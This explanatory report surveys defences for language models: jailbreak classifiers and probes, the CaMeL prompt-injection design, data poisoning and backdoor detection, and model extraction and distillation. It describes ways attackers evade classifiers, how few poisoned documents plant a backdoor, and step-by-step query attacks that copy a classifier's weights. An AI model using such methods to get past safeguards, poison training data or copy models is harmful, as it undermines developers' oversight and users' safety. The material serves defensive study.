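Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails against universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most questions in a dangerous subject. They mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One version permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers in four steps:

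1. They used a model without safety training to write questions and answers in every category, both harmless and harmful.
2. They varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods.
3. They had a model generate further attacks.
4. They fine-tuned one Claude model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

The output classifier estimates, after every token, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, so users can still read an answer as the model produces it. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. When Anthropic wants to forbid something new, it can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

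Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real service.

A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, while safety training alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty.

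Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the question and answer together. This took 50% more compute, so the researchers added a less compute-intensive classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the exchange classifier. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses activations the main model has already computed. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

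| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

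The reduction in cost is much clearer than the gain in security. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests. Attackers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some for the version with two language-model stages, after substantial effort with automated tools. Even so, one serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours is a strong result for a system that refuses one request in 2,000.

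### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe takes the activations at one of the model's middle layers, multiplies them by learned weights to get a score for each token, and averages the scores. If the average is above a threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a language-model classifier does.

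Averaging token scores fails on long prompts. If each token in a hostile passage of 50 tokens scores +5 and every other token scores −1, the average is +2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which raises an alarm, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe in Google's tests missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

Training on long prompts largely solved this but cost 22 times as much. Google instead kept the short training examples and changed how the probe combines the scores. The chosen design computes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, since a long prompt has many scores that could be wrongly high. A design that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

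Kramár and colleagues compared the chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier:

| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attack help | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests that turn hostile over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
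| Requests altered by known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model rewrote as narratives | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe performs very well for what it costs to run, but it misses more than two-fifths of the rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. Some errors are probably unavoidable because harmless security work looks so much like an attack.

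### CaMeL: limiting what a deceived model can do

A guardrail has to recognise an attack. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), accepts that an injection may deceive a model and restricts what happens next. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent looks up Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tells him about a meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

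1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the messages, and writes a plan as a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value in the format that the plan specifies.
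4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. These tags are called capabilities.
5. Before sending the text, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool call and the tags and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the messages can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model never receives it. It can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. A policy could deny any recipient whose address came from the messages, but that would also block the legitimate task. The developer might instead allow only addresses within the company, and someone has to make such a choice for each tool.

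Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe this limit in general terms in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The design protects control flow, the set of steps the plan allows, but not the data passing through those steps. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear, and misleading images can steer the agent into the wrong branch. Policies help less here because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

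Two groups that developed rival defences have tested CaMeL:

| Benchmark and tester | Model | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | With CaMeL | Attack success rate, undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7% | 76.3% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, Du and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDyn, Du and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 0% | 53.7% | 0.2% |
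| DTap, Du and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 80.7% | 68.7% | 38.7% | 28.4% |

The two AgentDojo results show how much the loss of usefulness depends on the model and the setup. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% for the original system, which falls between them. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which are open-ended and require an agent to change its plan according to what it finds. Following legitimate instructions in a document is much like following injected ones, so a design that prevents the second tends to prevent the first as well.

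On DTap, a larger benchmark, most of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL still succeeded with it. Du and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the attacks targeted data the policies didn't cover. CaMeL's guarantee about control flow is therefore much narrower than a guarantee that an agent is safe.

CaMeL also makes agents slower and more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, found that CaMeL used 3.3 times as many tokens in total. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its tests. *ToolFence* (2026) found that tasks took an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds with an undefended agent. Users might accept that delay for a payment that runs in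 the background, but probably not in a live chat.

### What a laboratory can do and what its customers can do

A frontier laboratory can work on every layer. It can retrain the model, change its architecture and attach probes to its activations with almost no extra computation. It can also set thresholds using traffic from millions of users and pay people to spend thousands of hours attacking the system. But its model has to serve everyone, including chemistry students and security engineers, so the laboratory can block broad subjects only where the potential harm is severe. The laboratory also doesn't know which customers' records a particular company's agent should be allowed to open.

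A company that uses a closed model through an API can't retrain the model or read its activations. It benefits from the laboratory's safety training and filters, but has to enforce its own rules, such as who may receive a refund. It can change the prompt, add a guardrail and restrict the agent's tools. It can also build a system like CaMeL, which needs no access to the model's internals, if it maintains a policy for every tool. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so the company would still need other defences against jailbreaks. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can train its own probes, but has to provide any outside filters itself.

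The company's main advantage is knowing what its application is for. David C recommends ordinary software checks that limit the agent's actions whatever the model outputs. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads emails from strangers should then have only the tools the company would give a stranger. It could draft a reply for an employee to approve, for example, but not send it or search other customers' files, so a successful injection would produce a bad draft instead of a data leak.

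He also advises logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls may reveal them early. Some risk will remain, and he suggests a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

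## What can a team that trains its own model do about poisoned data and files?

Jailbreaks and prompt injection target a finished model. Attackers can also reach a custom model earlier, through the data and files that go into it. Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on past claims and uses it to summarise new ones. Poisoned data or malware could get in at five points:

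| Stage | What comes in | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Another organisation trains the base model | Text scraped from the web | Publish poisoned pages and wait for a scraper to collect them |
| The insurer downloads the base model | Weights and the code that loads them | Offer a backdoored copy, or hide malware in the file |
| The insurer collects its own data | Customers' claims, users' corrections, a contractor's labels | Submit poisoned records or labels |
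| The insurer assembles a fine-tuning set | All of the above, and perhaps text from another model | Alter or add examples in storage |
| The insurer releases the model | The finished file | Swap the file between training and deployment |

The insurer can control the last three stages fairly well. The risk from the first stage comes with the base model, whose training data the insurer usually can't inspect.

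### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes with half or double that amount of clean text. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, for 72 models in all.

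The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, the researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens in total. The poisoned share was therefore 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as large, but the attack needed about the same number of documents. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents.

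Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and notice, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting a page into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents, since an attacker who can get a page in can also make it longer.

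Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor survived this clean training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. With a second kind, the figure was 10.5%.

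When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the second trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, though they tested this in just one training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. An attacker who wants a useful backdoor therefore probably needs far more than 250 documents. But the attack worked better on larger models, and *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which covered 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters, also found larger models more susceptible.

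### Poison in the fine-tuning set

The insurer has more reason to worry about its fine-tuning set, which is small enough for a few hundred bad examples to matter. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal, or about 90 of the 24,500 examples in the whole set, was enough to create a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time.

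Classifiers have the same weakness. Bowers, Ali and colleagues found that the same small number of poisoned examples could backdoor the kind of guardrail that Anthropic uses, whatever the size of the training set (*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, 2026).

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an exception to the rule, an attack whose success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A team therefore can't treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit.

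### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Diluting a suspect batch of data with plenty of clean examples can backfire, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote it, but this copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, a new copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as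 long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect.

They found the same pattern in three other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with poison only | Rate with clean data too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names | The name Michael | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
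| Answers that game a test | A system prompt that asks for this | Broadly harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits mislabelled as 7 | A white patch | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment the training set stayed at 970 examples. Replacing four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate of harmful answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so training could link German to either one. It links German to the task, which is much more prominent. Ordinary conversations don't involve number lists, so the German never appears in them. The clean lists contain the task without the German, so when they are included, training links the German to the name instead.

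The researchers put this into a regression model. The share of the hidden behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

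The formula may also explain why extra clean data made no difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. For every poisoned example with the trigger, their fine-tuning sets always included a harmful request without it, followed by a refusal. Once the data contains that contrast, L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. But the formula is only a rough hypothesis. It doesn't explain, for example, why one of the language models learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

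In the third experiment, the clean examples that strengthened the backdoor most were the model's own answers to similar tasks. General instructions raised the rate of harmful answers only to 9.7%, and maths problems didn't raise it at all. Unfortunately, a team would normally choose clean data that resembles the task. The evidence comes from two small language models and one small image classifier, all trained on data the researchers built for the purpose, so nobody knows how often clean data strengthens a backdoor by accident or whether an attacker could rely on the effect. The results are still a good reason not to clear a supplier's batch by training a test model on that batch alone.

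The evidence is mixed on whether later training on clean data disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a clean round of preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor from the previous stage. The same kind of training barely weakened the backdoor of Hu and colleagues, from 92.0% to 91.3%. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly during further training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

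### What an ordinary security team can do

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two threats in a downloaded model. One is malicious code in the model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads them. This is ordinary malware, which security teams already know how to handle. The other is behaviour hidden in the weights, which a malware scanner can't find because the weights are only numbers.

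The best protection against malicious code in model files is a file format that can't hold code. Pickle, a Python format that many older model files use, can contain instructions that run during loading. Safetensors stores only the model's weights and a short description of them. If a model comes only as a pickle file, the team can scan it, open it on an isolated machine with no passwords or network connection, and save the weights in Safetensors format. The team should not rely on the scan alone, because scanners look for known dangerous instructions and may miss new ones. Some downloads also come with separate Python scripts, which the team should read before running or refuse to run.

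Signing protects a file from tampering on its way to the user. The publisher computes a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The insurer can sign its own model at the end of training and set up its servers to reject anything unsigned. But if the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages, the signature will still be valid.

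Provenance records serve a similar purpose for data. For each batch, the team notes where it came from, when it arrived, who has changed it and its checksum. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages can change after the publisher has reviewed them, which the team can detect with a checksum for each page. The records can't show that a batch was clean when it arrived, but if the insurer later learns that a contractor was compromised, it can use them to find all the affected examples and retrain without those examples.

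A security team can also limit who may edit the training data and cap how many examples the company accepts from any one customer account. A cap helps because many attacks depend on the number of poisoned examples, although an attacker may be able to open more accounts. None of this requires much knowledge of machine learning, and a company can do most of it with tools it already uses for software.

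### Filtering poisoned data

Simple filters remove duplicates, unreadable text and strange strings of characters. They would probably catch documents full of gibberish, but to stop a determined attacker, a filter must miss almost nothing. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned ones, an attacker can plant 25,000 and still get 250 through. Those 25,000 documents would have been only 0.016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model.

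False alarms matter less when filtering training data than they do for a guardrail, since nobody is waiting for an answer. A developer with billions of web pages can throw away 1% of the good ones with little harm. The insurer has less data to spare, and its filter might remove the rare claims that the model most needs to learn from. But if it has only a few thousand examples, its staff can read them all.

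Reading the data won't catch everything either, because poisoned examples can look harmless. The number lists in the German experiment contained nothing that a reader or a filter would flag. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made another model misaligned.

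### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Backdoor detection needs research skill, both to run the tools and to interpret what they find. Microsoft's scanner uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data.
2. It picks out phrases that might be triggers.
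3. It tests each phrase for signs of a backdoor. A trigger tends to hold the model's attention whatever else is in the prompt, for example, and often still works when part of it is missing.
4. It ranks the phrases by how suspicious they are.

The scanner needs the model's files but no training and no prior knowledge of the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

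Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well on backdoors with varied outputs. A backdoor may also leave too little trace for the scanner's first step to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

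*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods. It assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The most successful method simply added each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings. Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and turned up ordinary jailbreaks instead.

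The researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A defender could cover every one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but couldn't try every possible phrase. Some backdoors have no trigger phrase, such as those in one set of benchmark models that turned negative whenever the conversation was about a particular person. A high score can also be misleading. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

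Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, using only the weights and without running the models. But an attacker who knew the detection rule could train a model to defeat it.

Even when a team finds a backdoor, it may not be able to remove it. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors meant to stop a model refusing requests from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed a model's tone sometimes grew stronger after heavy deletion. Retraining from a trusted base model without the suspect data is usually safer, but a team can only do this if it has kept good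 records.

### Tests before release

Standard capability tests are almost useless for detecting poisoning. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, while the clean one scored 58.3%. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10%, but they could see this only because they had trained a matching clean model to compare against.

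A team that does its own fine-tuning can make such comparisons more easily than one that downloads a finished model. The insurer can train one version with a new contractor's data and one without, and ask both the same questions. It should test the model trained on the full mixture, because a backdoor may appear only there. Some prompts should include features that mark particular sources, such as a contractor's template or a customer's name, since any of these could act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, although they haven't tested whether this works.

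An ordinary security team can run comparisons like these once someone has written the questions, but the team will find only the behaviours that the questions cover. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to restrict what a deployed model can do, using the same limits on tools and permissions that reduce the damage from prompt injection. If the insurer's model can only write summaries, a backdoor can't make it send files or approve payments. The model could still leave a warning sign out of its summary of a fraudulent claim, so an employee should read the original documents before the company pays a large one.

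## How is a model behind a public API protected from copying and data leaks?

Suppose the insurer also trains a classifier that scores claims for signs of fraud, and lets repair shops query it through a public API before they submit a claim. Outsiders can't see the parameters, but every answer reveals a little about them. With unlimited queries, an attacker can copy the classifier, learn facts about the claims in its training data, and keep altering a fraudulent claim until it gets a low score.

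The attacker can also test attacks on the copy without the insurer noticing, and the copy doesn't have to be very accurate. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes another group's attack in which a substitute network agreed with its target on only about 80% of inputs, yet adversarial examples made for the substitute usually fooled the target.

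### A copy from three queries

Logistic regression is one of the simplest and most popular kinds of classifier. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. With two inputs, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the intercept b are secret. But anyone who receives p can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker knows the left side and chose the x's, so each query gives one linear equation. Three queries are enough for the three unknowns:

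| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −2 |

Copying a logistic regression with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions fitted to a range of datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Training a model on more data doesn't increase the number of queries needed to copy it.

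Researchers have copied models that they had trained on Amazon's commercial service. Copying one that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters on their own computer. After 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

If the API rounds its scores to two decimals, the three queries return 0.50, 0.73 and 0.12. The attacker calculates weights of 0.995 and −1.992, so the copy is still almost perfect. With one decimal, the scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, and the calculated weights are 0.847 and −2.197.

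More queries can correct this error. If x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ rises from 1 to 2, the rounded score jumps from 0.7 to 0.8 as the true score passes 0.75. At that point the weighted sum must be ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.099. Ten queries, each halving the range that contains the jump, place it within about 0.001 of x₁ = 1.099, so w₁ must be 1.

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

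If the API returns only a label, "suspicious" when p is above 0.5 and "normal" otherwise, the attacker can still find the decision boundary. The attacker holds x₂ at 1 and varies x₁ until the label changes, at x₁ = 2. With x₂ at 2, the label changes at x₁ = 4. The boundary is the line through those two points, and finding each point takes about ten queries. The attacker can't recover the size of the weights, because 10 and −20 would give the same labels as 1 and −2, but a fraudster needs only the boundary to know which claims will pass.

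In the experiments, copying a two-class logistic regression took about 2,050 queries when the scores were hidden, 50 times as many as when they were visible. A method that repeatedly retrained the copy reached 99% agreement with the original after 827 queries. Small neural networks were harder to copy. It took 108,200 queries on average to produce copies that agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test inputs. Returning only labels therefore protects a simple model very little, though it may make copying a larger one more expensive than paying to use it.

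### Recovering part of a production language model

Solving equations like these won't recover a whole language model, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. That layer turns h internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. Because the scores are all calculated from only h numbers, after h responses every new one is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent responses gives h. The same calculation gives the layer's weights, apart from a transformation that can't be determined from the scores.

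The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the scores. But OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which was enough to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the hidden dimension, h, of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct.

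OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the option to adjust token scores, or not allowing it in the same request as token probabilities. The attack costs ten times as much when it can't use both. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. Copying a language model's behaviour is a more serious threat, and it doesn't require learning any of the model's parameters.

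### The copying campaigns reported in 2026

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but copiers distil other companies' models, usually in breach of the terms of use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can collect.

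In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
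|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

OpenAI also found a campaign, in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25 to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. That month, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese companies and dates the campaigns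 back to at least late 2024.

The detailed counts come from the companies whose models were copied, which have commercial reasons to publicise them. The counts also measure traffic, so they don't show how much each student model gained. But two laboratories and three government agencies describe similar methods, so large-scale copying is clearly a problem for frontier laboratories. These accounts are weaker evidence of a risk to the insurer, because few companies would want its classifier.

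### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Copiers especially want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it contains steps the answer leaves out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes an OpenAI study in which student models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries. Laboratories therefore hide the full reasoning, much as a classifier's owner might hide its scores.

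Encrypting a model's hidden reasoning didn't fully protect it at first. OpenAI gave customers the encrypted reasoning to send back with their next request. Copiers moved it into a different conversation and asked a model to write it out, which sometimes worked without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has closed one such method of recovering another user's reasoning. Anthropic, which had a similar problem, now ties the reasoning of one recent model to the organisation that made the request, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports. Anthropic also trained two classifiers to recognise extraction attempts.

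Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that copiers collected 90% to 99% less data because of the company's new methods. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

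These are large improvements, but both companies measured their own defences, and copiers can still collect ordinary answers. A 99% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long its defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

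The defences also affect honest customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false positive rate as under 0.1%, which could mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so an honest customer may pay for a request that got no answer. Some developers also had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

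### Membership inference

An attacker may care more about the training data than about the model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a neighbour's medical claim, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Models tend to give the correct label a higher score on records they were trained on. The attacker queries the model with the record and guesses that it was in the training set if that score is unusually high.

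To judge whether a model's score for a record suggests the record was in its training data, an attacker can train other models on similar data and compare their scores for records inside and outside their training sets. The attack works best on models that have memorised their examples, so a team can reduce the risk by stopping training before the model does much better on training data than on held-out data. Hiding the scores gives only limited protection, because an attacker who sees only labels can test how much a record must change before its label does. Records used in training often need a larger change.

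Copying a model can make other leaks worse. In one case described by Tramèr and colleagues, an attacker could reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in a face recognition model's training set by querying the model about 800,000 times. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, and the attacker could then reconstruct the faces offline.

### Differential privacy and its cost

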